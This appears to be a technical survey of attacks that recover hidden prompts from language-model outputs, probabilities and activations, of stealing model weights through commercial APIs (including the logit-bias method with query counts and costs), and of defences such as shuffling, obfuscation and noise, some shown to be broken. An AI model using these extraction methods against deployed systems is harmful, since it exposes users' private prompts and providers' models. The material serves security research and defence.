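Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt through the target model 64 times at a high temperature to get varied replies. Their inverter encodes each reply separately, then generates the prompt from all the encodings together. Encoding the replies separately makes memory use grow in proportion to the number of replies instead of its square. Training took four hours on one GPU.

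The method recovered 41.0% of prompts exactly from plain Llama 2. Using 256 replies instead of 64 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. Recovery also depends on the kind of prompt. On ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, F1 fell from 79.5 to 29.5, and the method recovered almost no prompts exactly.

Text also can't reveal instructions that never affect it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that tells a model to act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a technologist. An attacker who doesn't know the word would recover only the historian instruction.

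Some APIs return the probability of each token the model wrote, which gives the attacker a little more information. In *DORY*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that words the model took from the prompt had 40% to 61% lower uncertainty (−log p) than its other words. Their attack, which requires no training, uses a language model to draft a prompt from the reply, with the low-uncertainty words listed as hints. It then runs the draft through the target model to find words that don't belong. On one collection of general instructions, DORY scored 22.6 BLEU and PILS scored 80.5, though PILS had trained on prompts from the same collection.

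### Knowing the weights helps little with text

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that works from the target's text replies but assumes the attacker has the target's weights. A trained encoder turns a reply into a series of vectors. The attacker feeds these to the target in place of token embeddings, and the target, with its weights unchanged, generates a guess at the prompt. Given one reply per prompt, the attack recovered an average of 10.4% of prompts exactly across eight collections of user prompts, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt.

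The target model's weights seem to contribute little to recovering the prompt. When Ye and colleagues used Qwen2 instead of the target to write out the prompt, exact match fell from 6.65% to 6.55% and BLEU from 35.2 to 33.4. An attacker without the weights could therefore use a public model with very little loss of accuracy, provided they had enough of the target's replies to train the encoder.

The attack also uses the weights to check guesses. In doubtful cases, it rewords the reply, recovers a prompt from each version, and keeps the prompt that makes the original reply most likely. This raised exact match only to 7.05%. Such a check can confirm a token when activations are available, but many prompts can produce the same reply. For example, "3-1" and "1+1" can both produce "2".

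### A language model that runs backwards

Suhail and Naidu need neither weights nor probabilities. Their attack, *PTP*, trains a language model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given a reply, it continues backwards into the prompt:

1. For each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the target writes a 256-token text that starts with that token.
2. The attacker reverses the order of the tokens and trains a new model on the results, starting from random weights. One pass takes about 38 million tokens from the target.
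3. The attacker fine-tunes this model on 400 real prompts and the target's replies to them.

On 100 ShareGPT prompts, with one reply to each from the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, the backwards model had a token F1 of 63.6 and a BLEU score of 63.1. The paper's own version of output2prompt had an F1 of only 21.0 but scored slightly higher on measures of meaning. The backwards model tends either to recover a prompt almost word for word or to get it badly wrong. For example, it turned a question about coordinating prices with competitors into one about "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier".

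The paper also reports an "exact match" of 64.8, but this can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full. Each fully recovered prompt has an F1 of 100, so the average F1 would have to be at least 64.8, and the reported average is lower.

The attack depends heavily on how well the inverter matches the target model. On replies from a Llama 2 chat model, the Qwen-based inverter had an F1 of 12. To recover prompts word for word, the attacker also needs the target's tokenizer.

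### What each signal is worth

Dong and colleagues, Morris and colleagues, Nazir and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each trained a T5-base inverter on Instruction-2M prompts and tested it on other prompts from the same collection.

| What the attacker sees | Target | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer activations at every position | Llama-3.1 | 61.4% | 96.9 |
| Probabilities over 32 steps | Llama-3.1, chat version | 32.6% | 81.1 |
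| Probabilities over 64 steps | Llama 2, chat version | 51.1% | 88.9 |
| Probabilities at one step | Llama 2, chat version | 24.3% | 72.9 |
| Text of 64 replies | Llama 2, chat version | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| Text of one reply | Llama 2, chat version | 0.0% | 65.1 |

On Llama-3.1, using probabilities instead of activations roughly halved exact match and made the shortfall in F1 six times as large. The activation inverter also trained on its data for only one pass, while PILS trained for 50. On Llama 2, using 64 replies instead of one step of probabilities lowered exact match only slightly and raised F1. Removing the repeated replies as well hurt recovery much more.

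The table isn't a strict ranking because the amount of training data varied, which matters a great deal. When Ye and colleagues tested the single-step probability attack on their own collections, with 15,000 training prompts for each, it recovered 0.05% of prompts exactly. Their results and those of Suhail and Naidu come from other prompts, so they can't go in the same table.

These prompts were also short, so the results probably understate the advantage of having activations. A longer prompt produces more activations but not necessarily a longer reply. Dong and colleagues used activations and known weights to recover most of a 4,112-token consultation. When Zhang and colleagues tried a text-only inverter on system prompts averaging 433 tokens, it returned an average of 204, so more than half of the text was missing before counting errors.

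## Stealing the weights first

An attacker who wants to run SipIt or a similar search against a secret model could try to steal its weights first, which security researchers call model extraction. The attacker sends the model queries and infers the weights from the answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes extraction as a step towards other attacks, such as recovering a model's training data. For recovering prompts from activations, a stolen model is useful only if it computes the same or nearly the same activations as the target.

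### Copying a model's answers or its weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models on BigML and Amazon, two services that let customers query machine-learning models online. For some kinds of model, they recovered the weights by solving equations. A logistic regression model, for example, gives an input x a probability p that satisfies

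log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

where the weights w and the number b are secret. Each query gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with ten inputs has 11 unknowns, so 11 suitable queries reveal all of them. If the service returns only a label and no probability, the attacker can train a new model on the labels, which the paper describes as less effective.

An attacker can recover the weights by solving equations, or train a different model to give similar answers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, calls the first exact extraction and the second functional imitation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a copy that is as accurate as the target on some task and one that gives nearly the same output for every input. Even the second kind of copy may not help the attacker recover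 prompts, because a model can be rotated in a way that changes its activations but not its outputs.

### How outputs reveal a model's width

Carlini and colleagues recovered weights from commercial language models by starting at the last layer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found nearly the same method at the same time. Let h be the model's final activation, with d entries, and let W be the output matrix, with one row per token. The scores for all the tokens (the logits) are

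z = Wh

Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width d of 4,096. Its score vectors have 128,256 entries but depend on only 4,096 numbers, so they all lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace.

The five-token model described earlier shows how an attacker can use this. Its scores are h₁, h₂, 0, h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁. Suppose two prompts happen to produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). The attacker doesn't see these activations, but does see the scores:

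(1, 1, 0, 2, 2) and (1, −1, 0, 0, 2)

A third prompt gives (3, 1, 0, 4, 6), which is twice the first vector plus the second. Every later vector is also a combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the model's width is two.

With real models, rounding errors make each new response slightly different from any combination of the earlier ones. The attacker puts all the responses in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much the responses vary in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The first d values are large and the rest are close to zero. Once Carlini and colleagues had collected slightly more than 2,048 responses from Pythia-1.4B, the values dropped sharply after the 2,048th, which matches the model's true width. For GPT-2 Small, they found a width of 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses 11 of its dimensions.

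### Recovering the output matrix

The same responses also reveal most of what there is to know about W. If the attacker puts d independent responses in the columns of a matrix Q, then

Q = WH

where the columns of H are the unknown final activations. In the five-token example, the two responses side by side are W multiplied by a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The attacker has W with its columns mixed together, but can't unmix them without knowing H. Using more than d responses reduces rounding errors but leaves the same ambiguity. The result is always WG for some unknown d × d matrix G.

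An API that returned every score would make this easy, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that did. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens to push them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. The attacker then took the difference between each biased token's log-probability and the first choice's, and subtracted the bias to get the difference between their original scores. Each query revealed four scores this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries per prompt.

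OpenAI gave the team permission to try this on five models. The query counts in the table are upper limits, and "est." marks estimates for attacks that the team chose not to carry out.

| Model | Width | Queries for width | Cost | Queries for output matrix | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 2 million | $1 | 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 4 million | $2 | 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 4 million | $2 | 4 million (est.) | $12 (est.) |
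| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 40 million | $200 | 400 million (est.) | $2,000 (est.) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 40 million | $800 | 400 million (est.) | $8,000 (est.) |

The estimate for recovering babbage-002's matrix may contain a misprint, since it lists the same number of queries as the estimate for finding the width but six times the cost. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices were almost identical to the real ones after the team corrected for G.

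Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Using nearly 6,000 responses, they found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted responses would have raised the estimate.

### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the team proposed was to stop users from combining a bias with log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still work out the scores by observing which token the model picks. The team's best method for this needed 3.7 queries per score.

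Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on that extra cost, and argued that it was a weak defence. After someone has paid to find a model's subspace, about d scores are enough to calculate all the others for any new prompt. That person could also publish the subspace so that nobody else would have to pay to find it. Removing the bias option would work, but customers use it for things like blocking unwanted words.

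By October 2025, few targets remained. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds.

### Narrowing down the unknown map

An attacker can learn more about G from the normalisation step just before the output matrix. This step gives every activation the same length, so the activations lie on a sphere. Learned scaling and offsets follow, but these can be treated as part of the linear step. Multiplying by a matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape shows how much the matrix stretches each direction. In two dimensions, if the attacker's recovered points lie on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, halving the long axis turns it back into a circle. The attacker still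 can't tell how far the circle has been rotated, because a rotated circle looks the same.

Fitting an ellipsoid in d dimensions requires about d(d + 3)/2 responses. For a width of 4,096, that is 8,394,752, compared with 4,096 to find the subspace alone. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

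The computation is an even bigger obstacle, because its running time grows with the sixth power of the width. The team recovered the ellipsoid of a model of width 64, and timed the fitting step at widths up to 256. Extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model, the running time was thousands of years on 64 processors, although the team warns against taking that figure too literally. At half the width, the computation would take a sixty-fourth of the time, which is still decades.

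Even after all this, the attacker would know W only up to a rotation. Carlini and colleagues prove that an attacker can't determine the rotation from the model's outputs, for the same reason that an attacker can't detect a rotation of the whole residual stream from them.

### Four billion missing parameters

These attacks recover the output matrix, which comes after the model's last layer, but activation inversion needs the weights at the start of the model. If activations leak after layer l, the attacker needs the embedding table and the first l layers to check a guess.

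Take a model of 8 billion parameters with the same dimensions as Llama-3-8B, and suppose activations leak after layer 16 of 32. The embedding table has one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of its 128,256 tokens:

128,256 × 4,096 ≈ 0.53 billion

The output matrix is the same size as the input embedding matrix. That leaves about 6.95 billion parameters for the 32 layers, or roughly 3.5 billion for the first 16. With the embedding matrix, the attacker needs about 4 billion parameters, half the model, and the output-layer attack provides none of them. Even if the activations leaked from the first layer, the attacker would still be missing about 0.75 billion.

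Some models, including GPT-2, use the embedding table as the output matrix. An attacker who stole that matrix would also have the embeddings, though still mixed by G, and would lack only the layers.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layer below. The last layer is easy to attack because it is linear, which confines the responses to a subspace whatever the activations are. The earlier layers are non-linear, and the attacker would have to work out their weights without seeing those layers' inputs.

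*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a short paper by an independent researcher, suggests that much of the lower layers may be impossible to recover from outputs. Khilar built a toy model whose inputs vary in only eight of 64 dimensions, and could change 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one weight matrix independently without affecting any output, because the changes only affect inputs that never occur. This wouldn't hinder activation inversion, because the changes don't affect the activations for real inputs either, so an attacker could use any of these versions of the matrix.

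### Exact extraction of small networks

For much simpler networks, attackers can recover the weights of every layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) attacked networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network's output is made up of flat pieces that meet at a sharp bend wherever a unit switches on or off.

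Suppose a network has a single unit and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 4)

The output is zero until 2x₁ + x₂ reaches 4. After that, it rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and by 3 for each unit of x₂. The attacker can measure these slopes by making tiny changes to the inputs near the bend, and learn that the first input's weight is twice the second's. Repeating this at the other bends gives the weights of the first layer. The attacker can then account for that layer's effect and attack the next one.

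The method recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters with roughly 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input.

Deeper networks were harder because the attacker can't tell on which side of a bend the unit is switched on. Other units also contribute to the slope, so the attacker sees only how much the slope changes there. The 2020 attack tried every combination of sides, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) avoided this search by nudging the inputs so that one unit's value changes much more than the others'. That unit's change reaches the output only if the unit is switched on. Repeating the test at about 200 points per unit gave a reliable answer for most layers.

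They tested this step on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, and it took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They didn't recover the rest of that network's weights. The 8-billion-parameter model in the estimate above is missing more than 3,000 times as many parameters as this network has in total.

Later work has relaxed some of the requirements. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) extracted networks using only the predicted class. Extracting 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) notes that the first attack to use only predicted classes works on limited models and takes exponential time.

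Model size and rounding still made weights hard to steal in 2026. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the faster attacks typically need models that compute with 64-bit numbers, so they don't apply to the larger 16-bit image models in that study. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave their attack privileged access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters, then improved the copy by training it on the target's labels. On two image classifiers, the copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

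### Why this doesn't carry over to language models

The attacks on ReLU networks rely on tiny changes to the input, but a language model's API accepts only whole tokens, so an attacker can't try anything between "Dana" and "Dave". Carlini and colleagues also point out that language models often replace ReLU with smooth functions, which have no sharp bends to find, and that their APIs return numbers with limited precision.

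Attention turns out to be easier to extract than one might expect. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study a single attention head that takes in vectors of width d and returns one number. Its secret weights are a vector v and a matrix M. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker sends sequences of just one vector x. With nothing else to attend to, the head returns x · v, so d queries reveal v.
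2. The attacker sends sequences of two vectors, u + eⱼ followed by eⱼ, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The head returns

y = vⱼ + σ(u · mⱼ)(u · v)

Here mⱼ is column j of M, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The attacker knows everything except u · mⱼ and can find it by inverting σ. Each query therefore gives one linear equation for mⱼ, and d queries with different choices of u determine mⱼ.

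The method takes d² + d queries in total, or about 17 million for a width d of 4,096. That is fewer than it took to extract the output matrix of ada or babbage. But the attacker must be able to send any vector and read the output precisely. The method also extends to a model with one layer and one head, provided that another algorithm can extract the ReLU network that follows the head.

Real models have many attention heads in each layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that different weights for several heads can produce exactly the same outputs. In a one-layer model, this ambiguity would not stop an attacker who saw the layer's full output, because any weights that reproduced that output would also reproduce the activations. But with 16 unknown layers between the tokens and the leaked activations, the attacker can neither choose a layer's input vectors freely nor see its output directly.

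### Training an imitation

Imitation is far more practical than exact extraction. The attacker collects the target's replies to many prompts and trains another model to give similar ones, a method called distillation. It requires no access to weights or activations and works on models of any size. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the approach to attacks on simpler systems, including one from 2020 that copied text classifiers by querying them with random words.

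Recent attacks also target a model's reasoning traces, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports attacks on commercial models. All its experiments together cost about $30,000 in API credits. By August 2026, the providers had introduced countermeasures that stopped the published attacks from reproducing the main results.

Such an imitation is a poor surrogate for activation inversion because it is trained only to match outputs, and models with identical outputs can have different activations. Biswas and colleagues explain that two models can make the same predictions with different parameters. The imitation may also differ in width or number of layers, in which case the attacker can't even subtract one model's activations from the other's.

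There is one exception, at the last layer. Suppose an imitation reproduced the target's scores exactly on every prompt. Writing W′ and h′ for its output matrix and final activation,

Wh = W′h′

If the columns of W are independent, this equation makes h a linear function of h′. An attacker who has the target's final activations for about d known texts could fit this linear map and then run a token-by-token search on the imitation. But an imitation trained on replies matches the scores only approximately, and its errors may be too large for the search to tell similar tokens apart. The equation also doesn't constrain the middle layers, where two models can do different computations and still produce the same scores.

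An attacker who can get the target's activations for their own texts has better options, such as training a surrogate or an inverter directly on those activations.

### Using outputs to identify the base model

Stealing part of the output layer may help an attacker more by revealing which public model the target came from. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a model's output subspace works as a signature. They took one complete output from a version of Pythia-70m and checked which models' subspaces contained it. Only the subspace of the version that produced the output did, and the models checked included versions saved just before and after it in training.

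If a company fine-tunes a public model without changing its output matrix, the new model's outputs stay in the public model's subspace. The attacker can then use one complete output to test whether each candidate public model is the one the company started from. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that collecting a full set of 4,096 outputs would cost about $512 on a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, so one would cost about 13 cents. The test fails if fine-tuning changed the output matrix, because even a slight change moves the subspace.

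An attacker may be able to identify the model from text alone. *From Models to Services* describes LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to specially written questions. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions, even without access to the system prompt. A match with a public model would give the attacker approximate values for all 4 billion missing parameters. It is unclear how much of a prompt the attacker could recover with those values, because results on GPT-2 and Llama-3 were very different.

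## Secret transformations and noise as defences

A company that relies on secret weights to protect prompts is using the weights as a key. Cryptographers judge such arrangements by Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out for military ciphers in 1883. It is safer to rely on a secret key than on a secret design because designs tend to leak, while a good key is short, known to few people and easy to replace.

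Weights make a poor key by this standard. The company can't cheaply replace them after a leak, and the same weights protect every user's prompts. Approximate weights can also work almost as well as the real ones, as the attacks on fine-tuned GPT-2 showed, whereas an ordinary key is useless if a single digit is wrong. An attacker who can query the model and train an inverter doesn't need the weights.

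Some defences instead hide a smaller secret, such as a shuffle or a linear map, and allow the attacker to know the model. Others add random noise.

### Shuffling the activations

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *PermLLM*, a way for a company and a user to run a model together without the user revealing the prompt or the company revealing the weights. The method splits each number in the computation into two random-looking shares that add up to it. For example, 7 might become 12 for the company and −5 for the user. With helper numbers from a third party, the company and the user can add and multiply the shared numbers without learning what they are.

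Other operations, such as the softmax function inside the attention step, are very slow to compute this way. PermLLM speeds them up by revealing the numbers in a random order. If x is a vector, π is the reordering and f is a function that treats every entry alike, then

π⁻¹[f(π[x])] = f(x)

One party can therefore compute f on the shuffled vector, and the two parties then restore the order together. The number of ways to order 4,096 entries has about 13,000 digits, and Zheng and colleagues consider shuffled values safe to reveal in practice.

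Shuffling an activation leaves its values unchanged, so an attacker who knows the weights can still check candidates against it without guessing the order. Suppose the candidate "Dana" would produce the activation (0.3, −1.2, 0.8), and the attacker sees (0.8, 0.3, −1.2). Both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8) when sorted, so they match. Another candidate, "Dave", might produce (0.4, −1.1, 0.8), which doesn't match in any order. PermLLM also shuffles the positions, so the attacker would have to compare each candidate with every leaked vector instead of one. That adds little time, because running the model takes much longer than comparing vectors.

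Thomas and colleagues adapted vocabulary matching to shuffled activations and found that it still worked against several kinds of shuffle and some defences that add noise. Pal and colleagues report about 100% accuracy in a few minutes. A secret rotation reveals less than a shuffle, because it preserves each vector's length but not its entries.

### Who sees the shuffled values

The attack is a threat only if the party that sees the shuffled values doesn't already know the prompt. In PermLLM, the company chooses the shuffle, and the user, who wrote the prompt, sees the result. The shuffle protects the company's weights from the user, and the secret shares keep the company from seeing the prompt.

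The user also receives the final vocabulary scores in shuffled form. Zheng and colleagues explain that a user who collected the unshuffled scores would learn about the embedding table, which in their model is also the output matrix. Carlini and colleagues used the same leak to recover output matrices through commercial APIs.

Thomas and colleagues assume a different arrangement, in which the party that sees the shuffled values knows the weights and wants the prompt. Ritual's *Cascade*, a blog post from the team's company, lists PermLLM, STIP and Centaur as schemes that the attack broke, and says all three expose shuffled activations to the party doing inference. In Zheng and colleagues' description of PermLLM, that party is the user, who already knows the prompt, so the attack doesn't reveal prompts in the scheme as they designed it. The attack would work if an operator moved the user's part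 of the computation to another machine that had the weights, perhaps because the user's phone was too slow.

PermLLM has a separate weakness in its third party, which learns the shuffle in advance. If the third party told the user the shuffle, the user could put the activations of their own prompts back in order and use the pairs of prompts and activations to train an inverter against a secret model.

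The sorting attack needs the weights to compute each candidate's activation. Pal and colleagues say they have extended their attack to secret weights for STIP and Centaur, but not for PermLLM. Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade as an alternative to shuffling. It divides a prompt's token positions among several machines so that no machine has all the activations. They report that Cascade resists their attack and earlier ones. Its privacy would depend on the machines not pooling their data.

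### A secret code for the vocabulary

Covariant obfuscation, which Lin and colleagues published in March 2026, shuffles the vocabulary instead of the activations. It suits a client, such as a hospital, that can download a model but needs a cloud provider's hardware to run it. The client uploads a disguised copy of the weights and then sends prompts in a code that only the client can read.

Suppose the client's secret code changes token 4437, which is "spirit" in GPT-2, to 120. The client moves row 4437 of the embedding table to row 120 and rearranges the output matrix in the same way. When the client sends 120, the server finds the vector for "spirit" in row 120 and continues as usual. Its reply is also in code, and the client translates it back.

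If the client did nothing else, the server could break the code by downloading the public model and finding which of its rows matched row 120. The client therefore multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret invertible matrices and adds Gaussian noise. The matrices put the activations in coordinates the server doesn't know, as a secret rotation would. The noise prevents exact matches but makes the model slightly less accurate.

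The server has every weight of the disguised model and sees every coded token, so it does not need to invert activations. It does not have the secret code, or the matrices and noise that hide the code. Lin and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows how the method works.

They consider three attacks by the server: looking for structural weaknesses in the disguise, training an inverter, and counting how often each coded token appears, as in breaking a substitution cipher. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model with 671 billion parameters, they report that the attacks they tested recovered less than 5% of tokens. Always guessing the most common token scores a few percent on ordinary text. The disguise lowered the model's accuracy by between 0% and 3.5%, and the disguised model ran about as fast as the original. In their tests, several earlier obfuscation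 methods lowered accuracy by more than 30% and still let attackers recover over half the tokens.

The designers ran these tests themselves, and the three threats they list don't include a server that knows part of a prompt's text. If a client's prompt includes a published contract and the server identifies it, the server can match the contract to the coded tokens and learn the code for every token in it. It can then read those tokens in all the client's other prompts until the client changes the code, which requires preparing and uploading the disguised weights again. A single contract would reveal the most common words, but not most names.

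The method is also of little use to a company that wants to keep its weights secret, because the client needs the original weights to prepare the disguised copy.

### A learned disguise without a key

Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, tested a lighter defence in October 2026 that leaves the provider's model unchanged. The user's computer looks up the token embeddings E and passes them through a small neural network, which adds a displacement Δ to each one. The provider receives only the result,

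Z = E + Δ

and runs its model on Z as if it were ordinary input. Roopa and Roopa trained the network for Qwen3.8-27B, an open Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters. The training rewarded displacements that turned each vector away from its original direction but left the model's answers unchanged.

Accuracy fell modestly, from 82.3% to 80.7% on 1,490 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The model got 68 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 45 right that it had answered wrongly. Almost all the new mistakes were on questions where it had been close to choosing another answer.

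As a simple measure of privacy, Roopa and Roopa looked up the token whose embedding was nearest to each disguised vector. The nearest token was wrong 30.1% of the time on the MMLU questions and 59.7% of the time on 96 short instructions, which were closer to the training text.

They then tried an attack that recovered all 2,794 content tokens in those 96 instructions. The attacker needs a copy of the network and the ability to run text through it:

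1. The attacker disguises some chosen text. Since the embedding table is public, the attacker knows E and can calculate Δ = Z − E.
2. From many such displacements, the attacker finds the 64 directions in which they vary most.
3. The attacker removes those directions from the victim's vectors and looks up the nearest token to what remains.

A three-dimensional example shows why this works. Let the embeddings be A = (1, 2, 0), B = (0, 1, 3) and C = (6, 1, 1), and suppose the network changes only the first coordinate. It changes A to (7, 2, 0), which is closest to C. An attacker who knows to ignore the first coordinate is left with (2, 0), which matches A exactly. In the real network, the displacements can use at most 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions, so at least 4,096 always carry the original embedding unchanged.

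Keeping the victim's network secret did not protect the prompts in these tests. Roopa and Roopa estimated the 64 directions from one trained version of the network, used them against another, and recovered every token in all 42 pairs of versions they tried. The versions whose training they describe either used the same random seed or continued from the same parent, so an independently trained network might be harder to attack. The network can also add random noise, but the noise was switched off during the tests.

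Roopa and Roopa expect that an attacker who can't run any copy of the network could still find the directions from ordinary traffic. About 70% of the MMLU tokens still decode correctly without any attack, and each gives the attacker a known embedding to compare with its disguised version. They haven't tested this. Their data and trained networks aren't public, so outsiders can't check the results.

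### What a per-user key might add

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, had already proposed a similar defence with a secret key for each user. Their network takes both the embedding h and the user's key k, and produces a disguised vector R(h, k). To make sure the key has an effect, the training penalises the network when two keys give similar vectors:

max(0, δ − ‖R(h, k₁) − R(h, k₂)‖)

The penalty is zero when the two vectors are at least δ apart. An attacker who runs the network with their own key should then get displacements that differ from the victim's.

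On Qwen3-32B, average accuracy across ten benchmarks was 74.8% with the defence and 74.7% without it. The true token was never among the ten nearest to its disguised vector. This is weak evidence of privacy, because Roopa and Roopa's attack recovered every token even though a nearest-token lookup failed on most of them. Cao and colleagues also report a low success rate for vocabulary matching.

The best evidence that the key helps comes from another test by Cao and colleagues, which Roopa and Roopa describe. An attacker who knew the network recovered everything when there was no key, nothing with the wrong key, and everything again with the right one. A good key should produce this pattern, but the attack with the wrong key may have been too weak. Different keys can move a vector to different places along the same directions. In the three-dimensional example, one user's key might add 6 to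 the first coordinate and another's might subtract 4. The two vectors would be 10 apart, enough to satisfy the penalty for any δ up to 10, but an attacker could still defeat both keys by ignoring the first coordinate.

A key would stop the subspace attack if it changed which directions the displacements used, or if the displacements covered all the dimensions. Roopa and Roopa tested neither case, and they know of no published test of this attack on a keyed network. Such a network must also give the same answers whatever the key, which may limit the directions the displacements can use.

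### Adding noise

Random noise needs no key, because an attacker who knows how much noise the user adds still doesn't know the values. Dong and colleagues tested several such defences, along with compression, on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They attacked the defended activations with their T5 inverter and measured how close the recovered text was in meaning to mental-health questions from real users. The table also shows the effect on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%.

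| Defence | Effect on MMLU score | Effect on the inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing weights to 4 bits | Slight drop | Almost none |
| Setting at least 70% of activation entries to zero | Close to guessing | Similarity still above 70 out of 100 |
| Input noise with standard deviation up to 0.005 | Negligible | Negligible |
| Input noise of 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost none |
| Input noise of 0.05 or 0.1 | Close to guessing | Attack fails |
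| Laplace noise on activations, ε = 5,000 | Mild drop | Almost none |

Only the two highest levels of input noise stopped the attack, and they made the model useless. But a similarity of 70 doesn't indicate a very accurate recovery. When Dong and colleagues attacked mental-health questions with surrogate models, similarities of 68 and 72 corresponded to token F1 scores of only 31 and 43. Setting most activation entries to zero therefore probably hid many of the words, but it also ruined the model's answers.

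The Laplace noise was meant to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output reveals about the input. With a privacy parameter of ε, switching to another input can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1, but for ε = 5,000 it has more than 2,000 digits, so the limit gives no real protection. At much lower values of ε, the inverter began to recover meaning while the model was still almost unusable.

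The gradient-based search, Token Basis Selection, did much worse and recovered nothing meaningful even at the highest ε (the least noise) that Dong and colleagues tested. A defender who tested only that attack would have concluded that a little noise was enough. An attacker could also probably make an inverter more accurate by training it on noisy activations.

Noise helps less if the same text leaks repeatedly. An attacker who captures the activations for a company's standard instructions 100 times, each time with independent noise, can average them and reduce the noise to a tenth.

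### Noise in carefully chosen directions

Adding equal noise in every direction may be wasteful, because some directions affect a model's predictions much more than others. A defender could put most of the noise in directions where it does little harm to predictions but makes prompts hard to tell apart. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, May 2026) examines this idea for Gaussian noise.

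Bell considers an attacker who sees a noisy activation from the last token of a prompt and has to pick the right prompt from a large set. On Mistral-7B, one carefully shaped kind of noise reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%. Other kinds of noise that did the same damage to the model's predictions left the success rate at 93% to 95%.

That attacker simply chose the prompt with the nearest activation. When the attacker knew the shape of the noise, success rose to 100%. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes its size in each direction, and c is a candidate's activation, the best choice is the candidate that minimises

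(a − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − c)

where a is the noisy activation. This gives little weight to directions with a lot of noise and much more to directions with little. Roopa and Roopa's attack does much the same when it removes the directions that contain the displacements.

Bell tested 1,536 Gaussian noise covariances against an attacker who knew the covariance, and none gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. The "empty middle" in the paper's title refers to this gap.

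A theorem in the paper helps explain why the trade-off is so hard. Choose units for each direction so that a small change of a given size does equal damage to the model's predictions in every direction. If the noise has variance sᵢ in direction i, the expected damage is approximately

½(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)

If the defender can tolerate damage K, the variances add up to at most 2K, so at least one direction must have a variance of 2K/d or less. Two activations that differ by ρ in that direction are at least

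ρ / √(2K/d) = ρ√(d/2K)

standard deviations apart. With 4,096 dimensions and both ρ and K equal to 1, that is about 45 standard deviations, so an attacker could easily tell the two apart. Wider models make the problem worse because the defender has to divide the same total among more directions.

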